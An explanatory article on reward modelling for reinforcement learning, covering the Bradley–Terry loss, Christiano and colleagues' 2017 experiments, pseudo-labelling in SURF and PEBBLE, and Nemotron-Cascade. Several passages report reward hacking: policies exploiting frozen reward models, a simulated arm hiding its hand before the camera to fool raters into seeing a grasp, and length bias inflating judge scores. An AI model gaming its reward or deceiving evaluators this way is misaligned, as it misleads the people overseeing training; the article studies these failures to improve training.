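# Training reward models from human comparisons, self-supervised signals, or both

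## Reward models and the two kinds of signal that train them

A reward model is a trained network that scores a behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the policy, tries things, receives a number for each attempt and shifts towards whatever earned higher numbers. In chess, the rules of the game supply that number. Reward models are used where no rule supplies it. They usually learn their scores from human judgement, with a person looking at two behaviours and picking the better one. A growing body of work supplements or replaces those choices with signals that a program can compute from unlabelled data, or from the model being trained, without collecting new human judgements.

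### Tasks without a written reward

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples of household tasks whose rewards are hard to specify, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A program that rewards the robot has to compute the reward from the robot's sensor readings, and nobody knows how to write "properly scrambled" as a formula over those readings. A rough formula is easy to write, but reinforcement learning will often find behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person who wrote it wanted.

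Some text is also hard to score automatically. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run generated code against tests. But in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent interactions as tasks where several outcomes may be valid and no deterministic check exists. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert compares two chatbots' short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, but most readers will like one better.

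People could demonstrate the task instead, but some robots have too many joints, or a shape too unlike a human's, for anyone to show them what to do. People could also watch and score every attempt, but reinforcement learning can need thousands of hours of experience, so this would be too expensive. Christiano and colleagues collected a modest number of human judgements, trained a network to predict them, and used it to score the rest. They asked for comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. In this setting, an expert comparison is a competent person's judgement of which of two behaviours is better. That person need not be a specialist, and most of the raters in 2017 were contractors with a one- or two-sentence description of the task.

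### The training loop

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) divides the procedure into four phases. First, the current policy acts, and the system stores short segments of what it did. Second, a labeller compares pairs of segments. Third, the system fits the reward model to the comparisons collected so far. Fourth, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores. The cycle then repeats, which matters because a better policy does things that the early comparisons didn't cover.

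For language models the loop has an extra term. The policy starts as a model that can already write, and developers do not want to wreck it while chasing a higher score. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, state the usual objective, which the policy is to make as large as possible:

average score of the policy's answers − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

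KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the starting model. The number λ sets how heavily this movement is penalised. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and at a very high λ the policy hardly changes. The penalty preserves what the model learned earlier and limits overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. A simulated robot usually begins with a random policy, which is not worth staying close to, so Christiano and colleagues maximised the predicted reward without this penalty.

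### From comparisons to scores

A comparison says which behaviour won, but the policy needs a number. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, derives it from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths combined. Write each strength as e raised to a score, with a for the score of item A and b for the score of item B, and the chance of preferring A becomes

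P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the choice the person actually made. When the person chose A, that is

loss = −ln P(A over B) = ln(1 + e^−(a − b))

Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, e^−0.8 is about 0.45, and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/1.45, or 0.69. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.37. If the person had chosen B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.31, the loss would be 1.17. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the labelled pairs, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly affects the adjustment more than one it ranks correctly.

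If we add 5 to both scores, they become 6.2 and 5.4. The difference is still 0.8, so the probability is still 0.69 and the loss still 0.37. In the first form of the equation, the extra factor e⁵ cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, however many we collect. With language models, both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the constant may also differ from one prompt to the next, as Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*. This means we can't conclude that a poem with a score of 1.2 is better than a tax answer with a score of 0.4.

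This does not affect the objective above, because adding a constant to every answer's score for a given prompt raises the average by the same amount whatever the policy does, so the same policy comes out best. Engineers still constrain the scores to keep training stable. Christiano and colleagues normalised them to a mean of zero and a fixed spread, and Fan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores. The size of the gap between two scores, unlike its position, affects the predicted preference. A gap of 0.8 corresponds to odds of about 2.2 to 1 that the higher-scoring answer is preferred. Doubling every score would widen the gap to 1.6, or odds of about 5 to 1.

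The formula is as much a convenience as a theory of preference. Lambert objects that human preferences change over time, depend on how the question is framed, and sometimes form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Giving each option a single score cannot reproduce such a cycle.

### Self-supervised signals

A self-supervised signal is a training target that a program computes from unlabelled data or from the model itself, without new human judgement. A familiar example is next-word prediction, where the target is the word that comes next in the text. Researchers have used these signals in reward modelling in six main ways.

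- A reward model trained on some human comparisons can label further pairs itself. These are pseudo-labels, and *SURF* (2022) trains on one only when the model's confidence exceeds a threshold.
- The reward network can learn to predict how its environment responds to actions alongside learning preferences, as in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022).
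- Pretraining can come before any human label: in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) the network first learns to tell different policies' outputs apart.
- Raw data can yield ready-made comparisons, for example between the true continuation of a web text and a continuation taken from elsewhere (Fan and colleagues' method), or between an image caption and a corrupted copy, as in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026).
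- An algorithm can search for labels that cohere, meaning that each is predictable from the others and none contradict, which is the approach of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025).
- The reward model can grade the policy's own fresh answers and retrain on the above-average ones against the below-average ones, as Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, propose.

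"Self-supervised" describes the training signal, not necessarily the whole pipeline. Wang and colleagues' reward model learns from ordinary preference pairs before it grades anything, and pseudo-labels extend existing human comparisons. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) makes the same point about coherence methods, which are unsupervised on their own but semi-supervised as one stage of a full training run. Even raw web text is written by people. These methods reduce the need for new human judgements. Whether unlabelled data can ever determine what people prefer is a separate dispute.

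AI feedback belongs with human comparisons rather than with self-supervised signals. In AI feedback, a second language model, often a stronger one, reads two answers and picks the better. No person labels the pair, but developers have usually trained the judging model on human preferences, which then influence its choices. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to a 2022 chat assistant whose reward model learned harmlessness from a language model's labels and helpfulness from people's. Yang and colleagues accordingly class AI judges and ordinary reward models together as "human-grounded". Wang and colleagues add that labels from an outside judge limit the reward model to what the judge can do.

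*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a chat model, shows how easily reliance on human comparisons can be overlooked. Its final stage uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, but doesn't use the human choices. All the rewards come from an off-the-shelf reward model of the Skywork family, so the stage needed no new comparisons. However, Skywork's developers had trained that family on a large, filtered collection of preference pairs.

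### Judging the policy without the true reward

The ground-truth reward is the true measure of success on a task. If training doesn't use it, researchers still have to find out whether the policy improved, and they have four usual ways to do so.

In simulated robotics and video games, a true reward often exists, and experimenters hide it from the policy during training. A simulated teacher, a program that answers comparison questions using the hidden reward, replaces the person, and the experimenters then score the policy on that same reward. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses this method and reports averages over ten runs. The method is cheap and repeatable, and it measures exactly how much performance is lost by training on the learned reward. However, it only covers tasks that never needed a reward model, and the simulated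 teacher may be more consistent than any person. The benchmark reward can also be a poor measure of what people want. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large torques from the standard robot tasks, because people can't see torques in a video. They also stopped episodes from ending when the robot fell over, because the ending gave the policy information about the goal that it was supposed to learn only from comparisons.

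Checkable answers serve the same purpose for mathematics and code. Researchers train the policy on the reward model's scores, then count how many held-out problems it solves correctly. The count is hard to dispute, but it covers only the final answer. Zhong and colleagues note that a model can reach the right result through faulty reasoning, and a program can pass incomplete tests while doing something its author never intended. A gain in arithmetic is also weak evidence about tact or any other quality that made a reward model necessary.

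For open-ended text, many researchers treat the judgments of a stronger reward model or a language-model judge as ground truth. Razin and colleagues relabelled their training pairs with scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model, and then measured policies by ArmoRM's scores. This allows controlled experiments that would be far too expensive with people. However, any error in the judge counts as correct, and a policy that has learned to exploit a bias shared by the judge and the reward model used in training will appear to improve. A bias toward longer answers is common. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and concluded that its 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the benchmark score mainly by making answers longer. Answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model.

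Human raters are the most direct check, and for a task such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, they are the only one. They are slow and costly, and can judge only what they see. The instability Lambert describes in preference labels affects raters who evaluate results at the end of an experiment as much as those who label data at the start. Yang and colleagues add that on tasks near or beyond expert level, raters may need a model's help to spot mistakes, which brings back some of the dependence on models that human rating was meant to avoid.

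### Why pairwise accuracy does not settle the matter

All four checks require training a policy, or at least sampling from one. It is much quicker to test the reward model directly by measuring its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs on which it scores the preferred item higher. Public benchmarks such as RewardBench measure this, and much of the literature reports little else. Lambert calls the result "a proxy for a proxy", and *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) describes a "proxy gap" between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it.

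One of several causes of the gap is that benchmark pairs come from other models, while in training the reward model scores only the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues trained otherwise similar reward models on different mixtures of the two kinds of answers. The one trained only on other models' answers was right on 76% of pairs from other models but 59% of pairs from the policy. The one trained only on the policy's answers was right on 63% and 66%, respectively. A typical benchmark would rank the first well ahead, yet across these experiments the reward models with high accuracy on other models' answers and low accuracy on the policy's were poor at improving the policy.

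Accuracy also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 count as one correct ranking, and so do scores of 0.401 and 0.400. Reinforcement learning shifts probability towards answers that score above the policy's average, and the shift is larger when the margin is larger. If the likely answers all score about the same, the policy changes very little. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of the scores raised to the power −1/3. Other things equal, a thousandfold fall in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. They then built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, and put all the reward models on a common scale for a fair comparison. The policy trained on this model improved more slowly than policies trained on reward models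 that ranked about two-thirds of pairs correctly.

Accuracy still matters. The faster runs levelled off sooner and could eventually decline, and that is where an inaccurate reward model does harm. How much accuracy matters also depends on how the reward model is used. In best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice, however small the gaps between its scores. An imperfect one can still fail badly, because a single mistakenly high score is enough to get a bad answer selected. In one of Fan and colleagues' tests, a reward model that had improved on a benchmark ended up choosing worse than chance as N grew.

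*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some of a reward model's wrong rankings are harmless to the policy or even help it, and proposes measures that weight errors by the harm they do. These measures usually correlate with the trained policy's performance better than plain accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

*R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy in separate runs under the same set-up. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests one policy kept improving while the other collapsed. A reward model can also be more useful for training than its accuracy suggests. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one, trained without any labels, that may be less accurate than the best supervised models at locating the faulty step in a solution but remains competitive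 with them as a source of reward.

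## Human comparisons alone: Atari games and simulated robots, 2017

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained policies to control simulated robots and play Atari games using only a reward learned from human comparisons. Other researchers had learned from human comparisons before, but on much smaller problems and often with rewards built from hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. They used no self-supervised signal, so their experiments show how well human comparisons work on their own.

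### Three processes running together

Three processes run in parallel: one trains the policy, one chooses pairs of clips to show a person, and one refits the reward model to the person's answers. The reward therefore keeps changing while the policy learns from it, so Christiano and colleagues chose policy-gradient algorithms, a family of reinforcement learning methods that had already worked with changing rewards.

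Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers.

The reward model scores every moment of a clip, and the Bradley–Terry loss compares the two clips' total scores. The policy thus receives a reward at every step, although people only judged whole clips. The loss also allows for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. If the scores imply a probability P that the person prefers the left clip, the model predicts 0.9P + 0.05. The prediction can't go below 5% or above 95%, so one mistaken label can add at most −ln 0.05, or about 3, to the loss. Without this cap, a mistaken label on a pair with a very large score gap would push the network strongly in the wrong direction.

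The reward model is an ensemble of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the stored comparisons, drawn with replacement, so the sample repeats some comparisons and omits others. The system normalises the three scores and averages them to get the reward.

### Choosing questions by disagreement

The ensemble also determines which clips people see. The system draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict which clip the person will prefer, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) writes this disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that prefer the first clip. With three networks, the result is 0 if they all agree and 2/3 × 1/3, or about 0.22, if they split two to one. Any answer to a pair that splits the networks will show that at least one of them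 is wrong, whereas an answer to a pair they agree on will probably confirm their prediction.

Choosing pairs by disagreement has a mixed record. Christiano and colleagues found that it did worse than random choice on some tasks. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a follow-up with three of the same authors, went back to random pairs because using disagreement gave no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, found that it beat random choice on a simulated four-legged robot, even though the teacher judged more of the pairs to be ties.

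The number of labels already collected may explain some of this. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), when the ensemble started from 50 labels, choosing by disagreement scored 41.6 on a running task, compared with 34.2 for choosing at random. The gain was smaller with 25 starting labels, which were probably too few to make the disagreement meaningful, and with 100, which were probably enough to train a good reward model anyway. *LEMUR* (2026) tested a related measure of uncertainty and found only a modest gain over random choice. The amount of behaviour each question covered had a larger effect than the choice of clips.

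The networks in an ensemble can also disagree because two behaviours are about equally good, and labelling such a pair adds little information. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, address this for language models. Each network picks the best of 20 answers to a prompt, and prompts with widely scattered picks go to the labeller. The system drops pairs of answers that the individual networks rate as nearly equal. The ensemble labels the remaining prompts, but these labels train only the policy, whereas SURF trains the reward model on its own labels. With the same number of outside labels, AERO's policies had higher win rates than those of three other methods. However, the labeller was another reward model, which also judged the final policies.

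In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got better results by choosing pairs with a large predicted gap in quality than by choosing the most uncertain pairs. They matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as a sixth of the labels, which came from a language model. Random choice remains a strong baseline for robots, and for language models the pairs with the highest ensemble uncertainty may not be the best ones to label.

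### Results against the true reward

The robot experiments covered eight tasks in a physics simulator, such as making a one-legged "hopper" or a four-legged "ant" move to the right. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 human comparisons per task, a quarter of them on clips from an untrained policy. They compared the results with those of training on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher, and with those of ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

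With 700 labels, the policies nearly matched those trained on the true reward on all eight tasks, though training was less stable. With 1,400, they did slightly better than with the true reward. The paper suggests this is because the learned reward gives credit to any behaviour that usually comes before success, so the policy gets useful feedback earlier.

Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the simulated teacher's to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they were clearly better. This was partly because the instructions asked raters to prefer an ant that was standing upright, which helped it learn to move. For the hopper, raters were to look first at how far right its centre moved and, if that was roughly tied, at how high it was, which is close to a reward function in words. The robot results therefore show that comparisons can convey a goal that someone has already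 spelled out, which is easier than conveying one that nobody can spell out. Each human result comes from a single run, and one of the authors supplied the labels for two of the eight tasks.

The Atari games were harder than the simulated robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues collected 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games and blacked out the score display so that the reward model couldn't simply read it. Contractors played each game for five minutes before judging clips. With the simulated teacher, 3,300 labels were enough to match or come close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. Performance on Seaquest and Qbert got near that level more slowly, while performance on Space Invaders and Breakout improved a lot but never reached it.

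Training on human labels often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated labels. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" suggests that contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another and worked at uneven rates, which concentrated the labels in a few stretches of training. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In later robot experiments, Lee and colleagues reversed 10% of a simulated teacher's answers, and these errors alone often hurt performance badly.

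Training on human comparisons worked better than training on the true reward in Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by overtaking. A policy that acts at random rarely passes a car, so it rarely earns points to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards passing one. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, however, raters favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, and the resulting rewards trapped the policy in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. Human labels did clearly worse than simulated ones on three of the nine games in those experiments.

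### A backflip with no reward function

Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which the simulator had no reward. The hopper learned to do backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the training took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a working but much less elegant flip.

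Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a policy learned from about 1,300 to keep level with other cars in Enduro instead of passing them. These experiments are the closest to the method's real purpose and the hardest to assess, because the researchers provided the labels themselves and judged success by watching the videos.

Raters can also be fooled. In another experiment that OpenAI describes, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, and the raters approved because it looked like a grasp. Adding thick white lines to the scene helped them judge depth and solved that particular problem.

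### Why the comparisons must keep pace with the policy

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of the system at a time. In the most instructive one, they collected all the comparisons at the beginning, trained the reward model on them, and then trained the policy without any new labels. Performance was poor. In Pong, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of movements. Labelling mistakes can't explain this, because the labels came from an error-free simulated teacher.

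This probably happened because the early clips covered only part of the game. An untrained Pong player often misses the ball and seldom scores, so its clips provide plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about winning a point. As the policy improves, it reaches long rallies that no early comparison covered. Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that the reward model then has to estimate rewards for situations it has had no feedback on, and may set them too high.

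These errors don't average out, because training steers the policy towards behaviour that the reward model overrates and away from behaviour that it underrates. If the teacher keeps comparing new clips, some pairs will soon show an endless rally beside a point being won. The teacher prefers the clip of the point, and training on that choice lowers the reward model's estimate for the rallies.

Even a reward model from a successful run can be exploited once it is frozen. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their most successful runs, which had received labels throughout training, froze them, and trained new policies from scratch. This did not work significantly better than training the reward model and policy together in any of the nine games. It worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. The reward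 model had learned from the situations one policy encountered, and a new policy could encounter others. When the reward model continued to receive labels, the policy sometimes exploited it for a while, but Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting exploitation only with frozen reward models.

The 2017 system collects human comparisons fastest at the start and continues more slowly throughout training. In Atari, people make 500 comparisons before policy training begins, and the rate of new comparisons falls to about half its initial level by 5 million frames. The reward model trains on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips don't outweigh new ones. The exact schedule seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues tested rising, falling and constant rates with the same total number of comparisons and found no large difference on most tasks.

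### What comparisons supply and what they lack

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not by how much. In practice, the missing information mattered surprisingly little. In another ablation, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on comparisons. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that exact totals were hard to predict. On Atari, neither method was consistently better.

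A bigger limitation is that each answer provides little information. A choice between left and right carries at most one bit, and a person can make roughly 700 to 1,200 choices an hour at three to five seconds each. Ibarz and colleagues estimate the real yield at a few hundred bits an hour. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame, and judging single frames would have taken far more comparisons for the same result.

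People can only compare what the policy has already done, so comparisons alone also don't ensure that it tries a wide range of behavior. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where random play hardly ever reaches anything worth preferring, Ibarz and colleagues' policies made no progress from comparisons alone. Adding recorded games by an expert player got them started and, across the experiments, typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Lee and colleagues' later robot-training method, PEBBLE, gets started without an expert by training the policy to visit as wide a variety of states as possible before collecting any comparisons.

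Whether it is worth using fewer labels depends on how much they cost. In 2017, an Atari run took about $25 of computing and about $36 of human time at the US minimum wage. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. For language models, Singhal and colleagues call the cost of preference labels the main bottleneck.

### The same loss in a 2025 language model

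*Nemotron-Cascade*, NVIDIA's December 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, still uses a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The developers took the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, added a layer that outputs a single score, and trained it for one pass over 82,000 pairs of answers. About 46,000 of these came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgements. The team dropped pairs that the raters had judged about equal, whereas the 2017 system kept ties.

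The developers made some of the remaining pairs synthetically. They had a language model rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off topic, then had a stronger model answer the rewritten prompt. That answer became the rejected response to the original prompt, and a weaker model's answer to the original became the preferred one. This procedure determined which response was preferred, so even this reward model doesn't rest on human comparisons alone. More preference data also didn't always help. A version that started from a model already trained on about 15 million preference examples was ahead early on but finished slightly behind on RewardBench.

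The reward model supplied the reward for the first stage of reinforcement learning, which lasted about 800 steps. The prompts contained no maths or code, yet scores on those subjects rose too.

| Benchmark | 8B model, before | 8B model, after | 14B model, before | 14B model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 76.9 | 93.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 | 72.3 |
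| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| IFEval (strict instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 69.8 | 56.2 |

The developers attribute much of the improvement to shorter, less repetitive answers. They think the IFEval score fell partly because the requirements it checks, such as a word limit, conflict with the qualities people prefer. In the next stage, they used the reward model again for the 14B model, but only to rank answers that had already passed an automatic check for following the instructions. IFEval rose to 81.3, and ArenaHard fell slightly to 90.2.

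Unlike the 2017 system, this one collects no new human comparisons as the policy changes. Instead, the developers drew the policy's prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They left out maths after finding that including it lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. A larger reward model also helped. With a 7-billion-parameter version, training a different policy stayed stable for only 350 steps. The developers extended this to 950 by changing how they averaged the loss and limiting extreme rewards. The 72-billion-parameter version needed neither of these changes and no KL penalty.

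The developers suggested that a stronger reward model, such as a generative one that writes its assessment as text, might reduce the conflict with strict instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) made that change and reports that training on human preferences now has a negligible effect on instruction-following scores.

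## Filling in missing labels with the reward model's own guesses: SURF

In the 2017 experiments, people compared less than 1% of what the policies did, and the reward model learned nothing from the rest. *SURF*, which Park, Seo and colleagues developed for simulated robots in 2022, also trains the reward model on some unlabelled pairs of clips. It gives these pairs pseudo-labels, which are the reward model's own confident guesses about which clip the teacher would prefer. Pseudo-labelling came from image classification, and researchers have since applied it to language reward models too.

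### PEBBLE, the system underneath SURF

SURF changes how the reward model trains and otherwise follows *PEBBLE*, by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021). *PEBBLE* made two changes to the 2017 system so that it would learn more from each answer a teacher gives.

The first concerns the opening questions. An untrained robot moves at random, so its clips look much alike and a teacher has little basis for choosing between them. PEBBLE therefore begins with 10,000 steps of exploration with no task reward. For each state the robot reaches, the program finds the k-th most similar state in its memory and gives a reward equal to the logarithm of the distance between the two, so the states least like those seen before earn the most.

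The second change lets the policy reuse old experience. The 2017 algorithms discarded experience after learning from it. PEBBLE stores every step in a replay buffer and learns from it repeatedly, so it needs much less new experience. The stored rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes, so PEBBLE recomputes them all each time. On a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

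On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched a policy trained on the true reward, using 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher. A reimplementation of the 2017 method did worse than the version of it trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 answers. Lee and colleagues also gave comparisons themselves and taught the hopper to do a backflip with 50 of them, while the 2017 team had used 900. Another robot, trained on the benchmark's own reward, reached the maximum score while walking on one leg, but it walked on both legs after 200 human comparisons.

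### How SURF trains the reward model

SURF adds unlabelled pairs to PEBBLE's reward training as follows.

1. The teacher compares a small batch of pairs, which SURF picks by ensemble disagreement.
2. SURF draws many more pairs at random from the replay buffer. It takes 10 for every labelled pair if the total budget is at least 1,000 answers, and 100 for every labelled pair if the budget is smaller.
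3. The reward model predicts the winner of each unlabelled pair. If the predicted probability is above a threshold, usually 0.99, the prediction becomes a pseudo-label. Otherwise the pair doesn't count in that training step.
4. SURF crops the clips in time, keeping a random stretch of each one.
5. The reward model trains on both kinds of pair, with the loss

loss = average loss on the teacher's pairs + λ × average loss on the unlabelled pairs

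Both averages use the Bradley–Terry loss, and unlabelled pairs below the threshold contribute zero. Park and colleagues set λ to 1, so the two averages have equal weight. In most experiments, each training batch contained four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one.

Cropping turns one comparison into many slightly different ones. The original clips last 60 steps, and SURF cuts both clips in a pair to the same random length of 45 to 55 steps. The starting points can differ, but the lengths have to match, or a clip could win just by being longer. Cropping assumes that a teacher who preferred the full clip would also prefer the shortened one.

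### What the threshold lets in

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the higher-scoring clip has a predicted chance of winning above 0.99 only if the two clips' total predicted rewards differ by more than ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

Suppose the reward model gives one clip a total of 12.3 and another 7.0. The difference is 5.3, so the predicted probability that the first clip is preferred is 0.995, and SURF adds the pair to training with a pseudo-label. If the second clip had scored 10.9, the difference would be 1.4 and the probability 0.80, so SURF would leave the pair out. On three of the tasks, Park and colleagues used a stricter threshold of 0.999, which requires a difference of about 6.9.

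A threshold of 0.99 is less demanding than it sounds. The reward for each step ranges from −1 to 1 and a clip has 60 steps, so a steady difference of 0.08 per step is enough to pass. The probability is also only the reward model's own estimate, and a model trained on few labels can be wrong on far more than 1% of the pairs it rates at 0.99.

Cropping helps the model learn from pairs it already rates at 0.995, for which the loss on the full clips is only 0.005. SURF gets the pseudo-label from the full clips but computes the loss on the cropped ones, where the model may be less confident. If it gives the same winner a probability of 0.90 after cropping, the loss is 0.105, about twenty times as large. The model thus learns to give similar answers for slightly different views of the same behaviour.

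### How a confident mistake grows

Suppose a robot arm is learning to open a window, and in the few pairs the teacher has labelled, the teacher happened to prefer the faster arm every time. The reward model may learn to reward speed itself. Given an unlabelled pair in which a fast arm misses the handle and a slow arm starts to slide the window open, it predicts that the fast arm wins with probability 0.995. SURF accepts this prediction as a pseudo-label, and training on it slightly increases the reward for speed. Other pairs in which the model had favoured a fast arm at 0.98 now pass the threshold, and training on them reinforces the error. Meanwhile, the policy is learning to move fast, which fills the replay buffer with more clips of fast movement.

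One answer from the teacher on the original pair would correct the model strongly, because the loss would be −ln 0.005, or 5.3, compared with 0.005 for the wrong pseudo-label. But SURF asks the teacher about pairs on which the ensemble disagrees. If all three networks have learned to reward speed, they agree about this pair, and the teacher will probably never see it. However, SURF predicts the pseudo-labels afresh at every training step, so the mistaken label disappears if the teacher's answers on other pairs bring the probability below the threshold.

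Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed this problem in image classifiers in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Networks trained naively on their own labels overfitted to the incorrect ones, which is called confirmation bias. The researchers reduced it by guaranteeing a minimum number of properly labelled images in each batch. SURF's fixed share of teacher-labelled pairs should help in the same way, though those pairs can only correct mistakes they are relevant to.

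*STRAPPER* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty with preferences, which it calls the "similarity trap". In its example, two clips of a car driving smoothly are almost identical, but in one of them the car fails to avoid a pedestrian. The safe smooth clip is preferred to a third clip of clumsy but safe driving, which is in turn preferred to the clip where the car fails to avoid the pedestrian. Cropping might remove the moment that decided the comparison, although SURF cuts at most a quarter of a clip. Pseudo-labels also mostly strengthen distinctions that the reward model already makes. If the two smooth clips form a pair, a half-trained reward model will rate them about equal, and SURF will ignore the pair. This avoids teaching the model that the clips are equal, but the model also learns nothing about pedestrians from the pair.

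### The 2022 results

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six tasks with a robot arm and three with walking or running robots. An error-free simulated teacher supplied the labels. On each task, SURF and PEBBLE received the same number of labels, between 100 and 10,000. Each result is an average over five runs.

SURF outperformed PEBBLE on all six arm tasks, and on four of them it matched a policy trained on the true reward. In the window-opening task, it did so with 400 labels, whereas PEBBLE needed 2,500. SURF also outperformed PEBBLE on all three walking and running tasks. On a walking task where the robot worked from camera images instead of exact positions and speeds, SURF came close to true-reward training with 200 labels.

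The ablations used the walking task with 100 labels. Pseudo-labels and cropping each helped on their own, and using both worked best. Adding random noise to the clips instead of cropping them made performance worse. Thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 gave similar results, but 0.95, which accepts a difference of just 2.9, did worse. Using seven unlabelled pairs for every labelled one also hurt performance, probably because the reward model began to overfit to the unlabelled data. When Park and colleagues varied the number of labels from 50 to 400, SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was largest at 50 and 100.

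### Later tests with few labels

Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) later found in *STAR* that SURF can do worse than PEBBLE when labels are scarce. They compared the two on six tasks, deliberately using too few labels for either to match a policy trained on the true reward. On average, PEBBLE reached 53% of that policy's score and SURF reached 43%. SURF was behind on both the arm tasks and the walking and running tasks. Both were baselines in a paper proposing a competing method, and the window-opening task had only 100 labels instead of 400. Even so, the result makes it hard to treat the 2022 finding about very small budgets as a general rule.

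Bai and colleagues also examined value estimates on Cheetah Run, a task in which a two-legged robot learns to run. A value estimate is the training algorithm's prediction of how much reward the policy will collect from a given state onwards, with later rewards counting for less. Averaged over 10,000 states, SURF's estimates were 32% higher than what the policy actually earned under the true reward. Training steers the policy towards such overestimates, as it does towards behaviour the reward model overrates.

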